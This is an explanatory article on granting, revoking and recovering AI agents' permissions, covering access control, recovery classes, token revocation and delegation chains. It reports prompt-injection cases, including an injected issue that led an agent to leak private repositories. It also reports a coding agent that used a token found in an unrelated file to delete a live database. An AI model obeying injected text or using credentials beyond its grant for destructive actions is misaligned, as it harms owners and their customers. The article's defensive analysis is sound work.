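# Reversible permission grants for AI agents

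## What it means to grant an agent a permission

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools. It may search files, query a database, send messages, pay for things or change code, and the model chooses each step based on the result of the last. The agent needs access to somebody's files, accounts or money, so a person or an organisation has to decide what it may do, and to what. Access control is the part of computer security that deals with such decisions. It was developed for people who shared a machine and for programs whose behaviour was fixed in advance. As Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, agents mostly run on top of controls that engineers built for people and services.

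An example that Parkinson and colleagues also use shows most of the difficulties. A programmer keeps her code on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and the history of every change to them, and people report bugs and request features by posting "issues" there. The programmer connects a coding assistant to GitHub through an MCP server, a program that offers an agent a list of tools in a standard format (the Model Context Protocol). She first asks the assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository, and then to fix a failing build, the automated run that compiles and tests the code.

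### The terms

A *permission* is an operation that an agent may perform on a resource, such as reading the issues of one repository or writing to its code. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose vocabulary is still useful, defines a permission by the form of access alone, such as reading or writing. Parkinson and colleagues always pair the operation with the resource. Their definition suits agents better, because writing to a scratch repository is very different from writing to a company's payment code.

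A *grant* is the decision to give an agent one or more permissions. The older term for the recipient is "principal", the entity that holds authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. An agent can be a principal with its own identity, or it can act under its user's identity, as the coding assistant does. GitHub's controls therefore cannot distinguish the assistant's actions from its user's.

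To use a grant, the agent needs a *credential*: a token, key or session that it presents with each request. Here the credential is a personal access token, a string of characters that stands in for a password. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token can do only what its owner can do, and only within the scopes or permissions she selects. Creating a token makes the grant and issues the credential in one click, which is probably why people confuse the two. They are separate, though, since anyone who copies the token can use the grant, and the programmer may have pasted the same token into three different tools.

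An agent's *effective authority* is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through tools, credentials and other agents. It is often larger than the permissions anyone had in mind. GitHub (2026), in the instructions for its MCP server, describes a setting that loads only the tools the user names, and a read-only mode that removes every tool that can make changes, even one the user has named. But the same instructions suggest keeping the access token in an environment variable or a file on the user's machine. If the assistant can also run commands on that machine, it may be able to read the token and call GitHub directly, without being limited by the tool list. Parkinson and colleagues treat the gap between issued and effective authority as an open research problem, because whoever issues credentials can measure only the authority they issued, while security depends on everything the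 agent can do.

The remaining terms concern time. A *standing permission* stays in force until someone removes it. GitHub allows tokens with no expiry date unless an organisation has set a maximum lifetime. A *lease* ends at a set time unless someone renews it, so a token that expires after 30 days is a long lease. *Revocation* withdraws a permission so that the agent can no longer use it, which the programmer does by deleting the token. It does not undo what the agent has already done. If the assistant posted a foolish comment on Monday and she deletes the token on Tuesday, the comment is still there, and dealing with it is a separate job called *recovery*.

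### Grants and approvals

A grant allows an agent to take a kind of action from now on, including in ways that nobody has thought of yet. An approval is consent to a single action and ends once the agent has taken that action. People say "I gave it permission" in both cases.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems in which users set an agent's permissions. Some offer a choice modelled on mobile phones: "Always", "Once" or "Never". "Once" is an approval of a single action that the user can inspect, such as posting a particular comment on an issue. A user who clicks "Always" is making a grant, which requires her to judge a whole class of mostly future actions that the agent will take after reading material she has not seen.

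The same answer from a user can also have different effects in different systems. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that ChatGPT's chat mode asked for explicit approval of every action that fell under a permission policy. They found no way to approve such actions in advance. Two of the research systems in their survey, IsolateGPT and GAAP, instead turn the user's answer into a rule for later queries, so a click that the user may have meant for one action becomes a grant. Reversibility is a question only for grants, because an approval leaves no permission to revoke once it has been used.

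### Least privilege

The standard advice on how much to grant is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits how long privileges last as well as how broad they are, since no privileges are necessary once the job is complete. For the coding assistant, least privilege would mean permission to read the issues of one repository while it writes the summary, and afterwards either nothing or a small *baseline*, the set of permissions that an agent holds between tasks.

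The permissions an ordinary program needs can be listed, at least in principle. A nightly backup program, for example, reads certain folders and writes to one disk. Its author knows which operations it performs, so an administrator can list them once, and the list stays correct until somebody changes the program. In practice, programs often get more permissions than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the scripts that build and test code automatically, which found 99.8% of them over-privileged. This problem existed before agents, and better discipline would remove much of it. But for an agent, it is much less clear what the correct list would be.

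One reason is that people describe tasks in ordinary language. "Summarise the open issues" does not name an operation or a resource in a form that GitHub's controls could check, so a person or a program has to translate the request into permissions, which can be too narrow or too broad. The translation is easy for this request but harder for "Fix the failing build", which describes a desired result and leaves open almost everything about how to achieve it.

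The model chooses which tools to use while it runs, and anything it reads along the way can affect that choice, as well as the user's request. For example, anyone can post an issue in a public repository, and the issue can contain text addressed to the assistant. Security researchers call it prompt injection when the agent takes in such text as data and then follows it as an instruction. An administrator therefore cannot work out what the assistant will do from the programmer's request, the way they could work out what a backup program will do from its source code.

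The permissions the assistant needs also change as it works. To fix the build, it has to read the log of the failed run and then the code. If the fault is in the code, it needs permission to write to the repository's contents. If the fault is in the workflow file that defines the build, it needs another permission as well, since GitHub has a separate one for editing those files. The cause may also lie in a different repository that this one depends on. Nobody knows where the fault is until the assistant has done half the work, so a list of permissions that the programmer draws up beforehand can be both sufficient and minimal only by luck.

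Organisations commonly grant an agent permissions according to its role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes enterprises that give an agent a fixed set of credentials at deployment, covering everything an employee in that role might ever need. This was a reasonable compromise for human staff, because nobody could work out each person's access for every task. With an agent, it leaves every credential exposed, including those the current task doesn't use.

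Noyan also gives a reason for optimism. An agent receives its tasks as machine-readable text, so a classifier could read each task and work out which permissions it needs, which is not possible for an employee whose instructions are spoken. Ordinary language makes the list of permissions hard to write by hand, but it might also let software write the list. The argument seems sound for the first of the programmer's tasks and much weaker for the second, where the text of the request doesn't show which permissions are needed. Noyan concedes that a classifier will grant too many permissions if an attacker has tampered with the task description.

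### Too much or too often

The easiest way for the programmer to connect her assistant is with a "classic" token that has the `repo` scope. Parkinson and colleagues find that this gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository she can access. To summarise the issues of one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools on that repository.

The mismatch is larger than 40 against two, because a permission is an operation on a particular resource. In the worked example of Parkinson and colleagues the user has 50 repositories within reach. Forty tools on 50 repositories make 2,000 pairs, and the task needs two of them. (The product is a rough guide: a few tools, like the one that returns the user's own profile, do not act on any repository.)

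Carelessness only partly explains overly broad grants. In GitHub's published tool list for its server, the tools for listing and reading issues require the same `repo` scope as those for changing issues and opening a pull request (a proposal to merge new code). Someone using classic scopes cannot request a narrower one.

In 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs reported an attack on this arrangement that exploited the surplus permissions. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. Whatever the user had asked for, the agent could comply with the attacker because its token also covered the private repositories. Parkinson and colleagues, who recount the attack, say that a token restricted to reading the public repository would have prevented it. GitHub offers such "fine-grained" tokens.

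When the build fails, the narrow token cannot write, so the programmer has to go back to the settings page, choose an owner and repositories, and pick from dozens of permissions. If her organisation reviews fine-grained tokens, the new one can read only public material until an administrator approves it. Fine-grained tokens do not work for some jobs. GitHub lists several gaps, including repositories where the user is an outside collaborator and the Checks interface, which tools use to report build and test results. The broad setting also has limits. In the June 2026 release of GitHub's server, the tool that fetches build logs is in a group that the server does not load by default. An assistant on the default settings can therefore have far more access than it needs for the summary and still lack a tool that would help with the build.

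The programmer could also keep the standing grant small and let the assistant ask whenever it needs more. Fixing a build might take a dozen reads, a few edits and a pull request, and each of these could stop the work until she answers. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents they tried tend either to prompt the user frequently or to have a second language model review actions automatically, in which case the user can neither see much of that model's reasoning nor control it. Earlier research on permission systems had already found that people who face too many prompts grant more than they should. Users of one coding agent approved more than nine in ten of the prompts they saw. So the narrow setting tends to become almost as permissive as the broad one, while still interrupting the work.

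A broad grant gives the agent authority that its current task does not need, which it may then use by mistake or because of an injected instruction. Granting narrow permissions instead means interrupting the user at every step, and she may end up granting a broad one anyway to stop the interruptions.

The choice between granting too much and asking too often is uncomfortable partly because people assume that a grant is permanent. If the programmer could give the assistant write access for the length of the repair and be sure that it would end afterwards, either because she deletes a token or because a lease expires, she could grant access more readily and the assistant could ask less often. But any private code that an agent publishes during those twenty minutes stays public after its access ends. How much, then, does being able to take a permission back make the choice easier?

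## Taking back a permission and undoing what was done with it

Revoking a grant can only prevent actions the agent has not yet taken, so undoing earlier ones requires recovery. Recovery alone is not enough either. If the programmer restores a damaged file but leaves the token in place, the assistant may damage the file again.

### Four things an agent might have done

Suppose she also connected the assistant to her e-mail, and now withdraws all its access at once. It has already edited a file in the repository, e-mailed a customer about the bug, read a folder of customer records, and given an outside contractor access to the code.

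A file edit is relatively easy to undo. Revoking the assistant's access leaves the edit in place, but if the repository holds the previous version, the user can restore it in a minute. But revoking write permission can get in the way of recovery, because the assistant can then no longer restore the file itself. If it was halfway through renaming a function in thirty files, the user has to finish or reverse the job herself.

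By taking back the permission, she has prevented another e-mail, but the customer already has this one and may have read it. The best she can do is send a correction, which does not return things to how they were but may be good enough.

Reading the customer records changed nothing, so there is nothing to restore. But their contents are now in the assistant's context, the text that the model works from, and may turn up in anything it writes later. She can end the session and discard the context, which works as long as no copy has gone anywhere else. If the assistant has already sent the records to a stranger, nobody can make the stranger forget them. (Had the folder held passwords, she could at least have changed them.)

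The contractor has his own grant, which does not end when the assistant's does. To recover, she has to revoke his grant too, by removing him from the repository. But he may have already copied the code or given someone else access, and then she faces the same questions about what he did.

### Classes of recovery

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a scale that sorts an agent's actions by what it would take to recover from them. They applied it to a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, and the last column shows how many tools they put in each class.

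| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do by default | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changed | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The actor puts back the exact prior state | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on a budget that someone approved earlier | 18 (3.4%) |
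| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it: the action disclosed information or caused a loss beyond repair | Act only on explicit authorisation | 115 (21.5%) |

Exact restoration, which defines R1, has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or a copy made beforehand. The actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first of these conditions.

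The programmer's edited file meets all three if the repository is private, keeps its history, and nobody outside has used the faulty version yet. Her e-mail cannot meet them. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They classify giving the contractor access as R3, like other changes to access and credentials.

Reading the customer records is correctly rated R0 because the reading alone changed nothing, though it is probably the action that would worry her most. To catch a leak that may follow, Waghmare and Sufi's software tracks the session. Once the agent has read any data, every call that could carry data out counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

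*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scale for a different problem, which is how much of an agent's finished work a user can keep when she changes her mind partway through. In the paper, an action is *idempotent* if it leaves the world unchanged, like reading a file, and *reversible* if another action exactly cancels it, as deleting a new file cancels creating it. An action is *compensable* if it has no exact inverse but a further step makes the result acceptable, like cancelling a ticket for a fee. It is *irreversible* if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data.

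They derive what they call the irreversibility cost principle from these definitions. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, no planning can avoid the cost of compensating for it. After a conflicting irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new wishes. The proof for each class follows from its definition in about a line, so the difficulty is deciding which class an action belongs to.

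Zhai and colleagues classify a sent e-mail as compensable because the agent can send a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi classify it as irreversible because an outsider now knows something. Either can be right, depending on the e-mail. A correction is enough if the agent gave the wrong meeting time, but useless if it sent a customer list to the wrong address. Someone deciding whether to grant permission to send e-mail does not know which kind the agent will send, so treating sent e-mail as irreversible seems the better default.

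They also differ on who must be able to undo an action. Zhai and colleagues require only that an inverse exists. If an agent may delete calendar entries but not create them, deleting an entry is reversible by their definition, while Waghmare and Sufi would call it hard to recover because a person has to step in. Zhai and colleagues also hold that reading never needs undoing, since one can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point. This is reasonable for a user who wants a barbecue instead of an indoor dinner (one of their test cases), but cutting back the context does not retrieve a secret the agent has already passed on.

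### Compensation

Database designers had to deal with actions that have no exact inverse long before agent designers did. A transaction is a group of database operations that takes effect completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database usually locks the data a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so a transaction that lasts for hours delays others that need the same data. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga.

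In a saga, each step (T1, T2 and so on) has a compensating transaction (C1, C2 and so on). The database guarantees that either all the steps run, or the saga stops after some step Tj and the compensations run in reverse order, from Cj back to C1.

Garcia-Molina and Salem illustrate this with airline seats. If a step reserves a seat, its compensation subtracts one from the number of reservations. It must not restore the earlier number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled since. Compensation thus undoes the effect of an action without overwriting other people's changes. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) notes that compensation leaves the database in a consistent state, but not necessarily the state it would have reached without the original transaction.

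In a saga, the programmer names the compensation for each step by the time that step ends, before anyone knows whether it will be needed. An agent that works out a remedy only after something has gone wrong offers no comparable guarantee. Even a prepared compensation can fail, for instance because of a bug or a missing file, and then the system can neither finish the saga nor back out of it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest supplying alternative code or calling in a programmer, which they call inelegant but practical.

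Where compensations exist, an agent does not have to undo everything. Zhai and colleagues built a method that goes back only as far as the earliest action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, and compared it with undoing everything and restarting. Over 144 runs of each with the language model DeepSeek-V3, the results were of similar quality (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale, as judged by another model). The selective method discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, while restarting discarded 11.41. However, the tools were simulated, and the experimenters had labelled each one with its class. A corrected e-mail might also cause more harm with real recipients than it did in the simulation.

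Waghmare and Sufi tested real undo procedures on SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. An agent's tool created a table, and the test then deleted it. This restored the original state unless the table numbered its rows automatically, in which case deletion left behind an empty internal table that SQLite uses for counting. The leftover table is harmless, but it is an example of why they call creating a table compensable rather than restorable.

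A worse result came when somebody else had added a row before the undo. Deleting the table erased that person's row, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A check for later changes saved the row by refusing to carry out the undo. (Restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work in the same way.)

The tool that changes existing data gave a more encouraging result. It saves its change permanently before it returns, so a later rollback command had nothing to roll back. But if the test program had recorded the old value beforehand, it could restore that value, even after someone had changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the undo left the newer value alone. Each scenario used two small sets of invented data, and only one writer acted at a time, so the tests cannot show what happens when a person edits a row during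 recovery.

The same operation can be recoverable in one place and not in another. In the browser tests, an agent closed a tab that held a half-written draft. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text field in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and an unsaved editor with formatting came back empty in all three. If the page saved every change locally, the draft survived in each browser. These results make it hard to assign one class to "close tab". The browser alone may not explain the differences, because Safari ran in an ordinary desktop window and the others ran without one. The tests did not cover drafts that a website keeps on its own server, and they do not estimate how often agents lose people's work.

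### How far to trust the labels

Of the 536 tools in the registry, 203 change something, and Waghmare and Sufi label 115 of those irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. If these labels are right, revoking a permission and then restoring the earlier state can fully undo what was done with fewer than one in six of the tools that change anything. The counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool, and the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance.

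Their check on the labels was weak. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and gave 148 ratings, 139 of them by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, and 67 of the 73 that differed were higher, meaning harder to undo. The comparison is nearly worthless as a measure of accuracy because neither set of labels is an independent standard.

At the ends of the scale, R0 and R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with only 17 of 80 in the three classes between them. The review matched the registry on only one of the 31 tools listed there as restorable. Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would observe the change and who could reverse it, which are two of the three conditions for exact restoration. Both depend on where a tool is used and who uses it, so a label assigned to the tool alone is bound to be unreliable.

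MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but none of its marks can express that an action is compensable. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the marks into their classes, the translation disagreed with the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, and for 61 it changed whether the agent would have to ask first.

To test whether such labels would make an agent safer in use, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. They checked whether their software would have paused for approval before each recorded action. Attacks had succeeded in 47 runs, and they could trace the attack to a particular action in 29 of these. Their software would have paused before all 29 actions. A simple rule that requires approval for every write and never for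 a read would have caught 18 of them.

The 11 extra catches all depend on treating a web request as a way to send data out, which is reasonable, since an agent can put a secret into the address it requests. If web requests count as ordinary reads, the number of catches falls back to 18. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have produced 1,904 permission prompts, nine more than the simple rule's 1,895.

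That is a small drawback, but it means that classifying actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of prompts. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. Saving earlier versions of files, so that the agent could edit them without asking, removed only one prompt from the harmless runs. A coding agent might benefit more from this than agents that handle bookings and refunds, because it spends much of its time editing files.

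The replay also cannot show how many attacks the software would have prevented, because no agent was paused to wait for a user's answer. Users might have approved some of the attacks, since people who see many prompts tend to approve them. All the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

### Why a revocable grant can still be unsafe

People sometimes defend a broad grant by pointing out that they can always revoke it. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

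1. The owner can revoke the grant whenever she likes.
2. She will do so before the agent has caused serious harm.
3. If the agent has caused harm by then, she can undo it.
4. So a broad grant is about as safe as a narrow one.

Revoking a permission is not always simple, but suppose the person who granted it can do so whenever she likes. The argument then needs only one of two further premises to hold in every case. If she always revokes it in time, there is no serious harm to undo, and if she can undo everything the agent did with it, the timing matters much less.

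She will often be able to stop slow or repeated misuse in time. If the assistant posts one foolish comment a day, she can withdraw its access after the second, and that alone makes revocation worth having. But an agent can do a lot before a person notices. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed a developer's work at that speed. If the assistant discloses her files to someone else, she may not notice at all, because the files still look the same to her.

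The owner also cannot undo everything. Restoring a backup does not help once a stranger has read the customer records. Even when a backup could repair the damage, it has to survive. An agent with permission to edit only one file cannot change the backups, but an agent with permission over the whole account may be able to. An owner who grants broader permissions because she expects to be able to undo the damage may therefore be less able to undo it.

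This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database.

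The agent did this with a token that nobody had given it for the task. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, it found the token in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web domains, and founder Jer Crane said he had no idea it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, who works for the hosting company, Railway, describes much the same events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token covered the whole account. Railway offered narrower ones, but Abdelwahab concedes its token page did not make it obvious which to choose.

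Deleting the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it, but the agent called Railway's API directly, where deletion was immediate and could not be undone. To the customer, the backups also appeared to be gone that weekend. Crane said Railway kept them in the same volume, so deleting it erased them too, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded and only made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

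Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but the deletion had taken nine seconds. Revoking the token at that point could have prevented further damage, but it could not restore the deleted bookings. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

The data came back two days after the deletion. Railway keeps disaster backups at a separate site, whether or not customers have set up their own, and some copy must have survived where the token gave no access. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion turned out to be R3, hard to recover, although Crane had good reason to think it was R4. Recovering the data did not make up for the weekend that rental businesses had spent without their bookings and customer records.

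Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups. This improves recovery but leaves revocation unchanged. Recovery seems the right place to start, because hardly anyone can revoke a token within nine seconds, but most companies will notice within two days that their database is missing. The delay protects them only if the same token cannot cut it short, and it would not help if the agent had published the database instead of deleting it.

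## How revocation works and where it falls short

When an agent makes a request, some piece of software accepts or refuses it. For the programmer's coding assistant, this is usually GitHub's server, and for a file on her laptop it is the operating system. To revoke a permission, she has to make that software start refusing. Until it does, the assistant can do everything it could do before. The delay depends mostly on what the software checks before it accepts a request.

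### Four ways to withdraw a permission

| Method | Whom or what the owner must reach | When it takes effect | If the network or the issuer is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an entry from an access list | The system that holds the resource | The next time that system checks the list | The old entry stays in force |
| Cut an intermediary | The intermediary | At the next request | If the owner cannot reach it, it goes on forwarding requests; if it has crashed, the agent loses access |
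| Revoke a token | The issuer, and through it every service that accepts the token | At the next request if services ask the issuer each time; otherwise when a stored answer or the token itself expires | The token goes on working at any service that does not need to ask |
| Let a credential expire | Nobody | When its time runs out | It still ends, but an agent that should keep its access cannot renew it |

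An access list is stored with a resource and names everyone who may use it. Deleting an entry is about the simplest form of revocation, since there is one list and the owner controls it. But operating systems commonly check the list when a program opens a file and not at every later read, so an agent that already has the file open can keep reading it even after its entry is deleted.

The list also shows who has access but not why. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues give the example in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* of Alice, who lets Bob read a file and later adds Carol at Bob's request. The log shows only that Alice added Carol. If Bob later asks Alice to remove Carol, Alice must rely on memory to know whether he is entitled to ask.

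Some systems work without a list, so the owner has no entry to delete. Instead, the agent holds a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and entitles whoever holds it to use that resource. In 1974 David Redell described a solution in which the owner keeps the real capability and hands out a reference to an intermediary, now usually called a caretaker. The caretaker forwards requests until the owner disables it, and then everyone using it loses access at the same time.

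Bucci and colleagues describe a proposal by Alan Karp that applies much the same idea to agents. A conventional program, with no language model in it, holds all the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent never has a credential to leak or keep. In the strictest version, the agent can reach other services only through this program. That condition matters because disconnecting an intermediary, such as the programmer's MCP server, achieves little if the assistant can still read her token and use it directly.

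Most agents use tokens in practice. OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program act on someone's account at another company without that person's password. RFC 7009, the standard for revoking OAuth tokens, defines a revocation request that the program sends to the issuer. If the issuer is temporarily unavailable, the program has to assume that the token still works and try again later. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that a successful request invalidates one named token at the issuer, and that its effect elsewhere depends on how the deployment notifies other systems.

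If the token is a random string, a service has to look it up, so revocation takes effect at the next lookup. But many tokens are signed documents that a service can verify by itself. Revoking one doesn't change the document, so the service may keep accepting it until its expiry date. Signed tokens are popular because services can check them quickly without contacting the issuer, even while the issuer is down, but this also makes them slow to revoke. A service can keep its own list of revoked tokens. Bucci and colleagues recommend expiry dates here too, so that the service can remove a token from the list once it would have expired anyway.

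Expiry works without a revocation message. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes *heartbeat-bound* credentials, which extend this to agents that start other agents. A sub-agent's credential works only while its parent keeps proving, at regular intervals, that it is still live. If the design's assumptions about timing and keys hold, the sub-agent can continue for only a limited time after the owner revokes the parent. The drawback is that the sub-agents' credentials also stop working if the parent crashes.

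None of these methods lets a user revoke permission over a broken connection. Bucci and colleagues list revocability as a requirement for sharing, with the qualification "modulo network partitions". If the programmer cannot reach GitHub but the assistant can, she cannot revoke anything, and designers can only choose what happens until she reconnects. With an access list or a long-lived token, the permission continues until somebody can withdraw it. A short-lived credential expires unless somebody renews it, so an outage may leave a job half done. How long the credential should last depends on trade-offs that the next section compares.

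### When the agent has passed its permission on

An agent with a large task often gives parts of it to sub-agents, which also need permissions. The easiest way to grant these is to share a credential. Bucci and colleagues compare this to telling a friend your personal entry code for a night club. You can't shut the friend out without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came in. They use the word *delegation* only when the owner can revoke the recipient's permission separately and trace what the recipient did. A programmer who pastes one token into three tools hasn't delegated by this standard, because she can't cut off one tool without cutting off the other two.

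Bucci and colleagues advise against forbidding agents to delegate. An agent that isn't allowed to pass on a permission can still share its credential or relay another agent's requests, and then the log no longer records which agent did what. A revocation system therefore has to track permissions as agents pass them on.

Griffiths and Wade (1976) designed the authorisation mechanism for System R, IBM's experimental relational database. The creator of a table can grant others permission to use it and can allow them to pass that permission on. The system stores the time of each grant. When someone revokes a grant, the system also removes the grants that depended on it, leaving permissions as if the revoked grant had never existed.

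Suppose A owns a table and has already given D permission to read it and to pass that permission on. Then:

1. On Monday, A grants B the same permission.
2. On Tuesday, B grants it to C.
3. On Wednesday, C grants it to E.
4. On Thursday, D also grants it to C.
5. On Friday, A revokes B's grant.

B loses the permission, and B's grant to C is revoked with it. C can still read the table because of D's grant, so a system that cut off everyone below B would wrongly remove C's access. E loses its permission even though C keeps its own. When C granted it on Wednesday, C's only authority came from B, so C could not have made that grant without B's.

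Now suppose that C receives the permission from D on Thursday and then grants it to E a second time. This second grant rests on D's authority, so it should remain in force after Friday. But the original mechanism stored at most one grant of each kind from one user to another. If it kept only the Wednesday record, E would wrongly lose the permission. Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, fixed this by storing every grant with its own time, and proved the modified mechanism correct. Purdue University's 2005 lecture slides, *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, describe the basic scheme as essentially unchanged in the databases of the time.

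The owner does not always want a full cascade. If an employee moves to another department, the permissions she properly gave her colleagues can stay, but if she abused her position, it makes sense to remove them. Later database designs added a way to revoke without a cascade. The same distinction applies to an agent that hands work to others, since it may have finished its task or may have followed an injected instruction.

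Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, take up the problem for agents. Under their rule, an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one chain of unrevoked grants connects it to an original owner. If $G$ is the network of grants and $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents that such chains connect to an owner, then revoking a grant $e$ should remove the authority of exactly

$$\mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

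meaning the agents that had a chain before the revocation and have none after it.

This rule gives the same result as Griffiths and Wade's for C but not for E. E keeps its access because C's Wednesday grant hasn't been revoked and C still has authority through D. The older, stricter rule seems better if A is revoking because B was compromised, since C may have been acting on bad instructions on Wednesday. If B had simply finished its work, cutting off E would only cause disruption.

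Shared agents are common enough in the one set of agent workflows that Liu and colleagues tested to make the difference matter. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of several agents. In 13 of the 25, some agent had received authority from more than one parent. A simple cascade down the tree would have wrongly cut off a shared agent in 320 cases where another valid grant remained. (The repetitions make 500 runs, but only 25 different cases, so this says little about agents in general.)

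A cascade can also stop too early. If one company's agent delegates to another company's agent, a cascade through the first company's records will never reach the second agent. Liu and colleagues found sharing across company boundaries in 8 of the 25 cases.

Software can also handle revocation incorrectly when an owner withdraws several grants at once. Suppose B and D have both granted C a permission, and the owner withdraws both grants. If the program works out the effect of each withdrawal separately, it treats the other grant as still valid each time, so C keeps a permission that nobody is giving it any more. To avoid this, the program has to remove all the revoked grants before working out who should still have the permission.

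Their rule assumes that any one grant is enough, so it does not cover agents that need approval from two parents. It identifies which agents to cut off but does not deliver the revocation message, so the delays in the table still apply.

### Permissions that can only get narrower

Revocation can arrive late or miss someone, so it helps to pass on few permissions in the first place. In 2014, Google researchers and their colleagues introduced the *macaroon*, a token whose permissions any holder can narrow but nobody can widen. It relies on a message authentication code, a function that computes a short signature from a text and a secret key. Nobody can produce the signature without the key.

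The issuer has a secret key $K$ and gives the token an identifier $n$. The first signature is

$$s_0 = \mathrm{MAC}(K, n).$$

To add a restriction $c_1$, such as "read only", the holder uses the old signature as the key for the new one:

$$s_1 = \mathrm{MAC}(s_0, c_1).$$

It then passes on $n$, $c_1$ and $s_1$, and keeps $s_0$ to itself. The recipient can add a restriction $c_2$ in the same way, but it cannot remove $c_1$ because it would need $s_0$, which it cannot work out from $s_1$. A service that knows $K$ can recompute the chain, and accepts a request only if the last signature matches and the request satisfies every restriction.

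If GitHub issued tokens like this, the assistant could take a token for one repository, add the restrictions "read issues only" and "until 15:00", and hand it to a sub-agent without contacting anyone. *CAPMAS* (2026) proposes this kind of offline narrowing for systems with many cooperating agents. With Token Exchange, OAuth's own method for delegation, the agent must get a token for the next agent in the chain from an issuer.

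When an agent narrows a token offline for a sub-agent, the issuer has no record of the new token and cannot revoke it alone. The issuer can reject the identifier $n$, which disables the original token and everything derived from it, or wait for the token to expire at 15:00. With token exchange, the issuer can record each token and who received it, but agents cannot delegate while the issuer is down. Offline narrowing seems to suit short tasks with a deadline in the token, and token exchange seems to suit sub-agents that run for days.

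Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a program of about 160 lines that uses the exchange approach. Every delegation and tool call goes through it, and revoking a token also disables its descendants. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent could take 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad token. The contrast is less impressive than it looks because they designed the program to limit the sub-agent to exactly what it had received, and the environment was artificial. Both also work for VotalAI, which sells software for this purpose. Still, the result shows why narrowing permissions matters if a revocation takes ten minutes to arrive, since the sub-agent can do only one or two things in that time.

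*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) asks for considerably more. The paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes how chains of agents should hand on tasks, but nothing has been built yet. An agent that delegates should pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs, down to particular operations on particular rows of data. It should also need separate permission to delegate at all, because an agent may do a job well without being able to judge whether another agent is trustworthy. An agent that can't make that judgment would ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer.

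One proposal is to narrow permissions with tokens based on macaroons. An alarm, such as a sudden fall in an agent's reputation score, would immediately invalidate tokens across the whole delegation chain. People should also be able to withdraw their consent at any time, though "subject to agreement terms or exit penalties".

The narrowing is feasible with known techniques. Invalidating the whole chain immediately is harder, especially when different companies run the agents and some of their services verify tokens locally. It would also cut off shared agents that have another valid grant, which is the mistake Liu and colleagues try to avoid. Perhaps that is acceptable in an emergency if those agents can regain access quickly.

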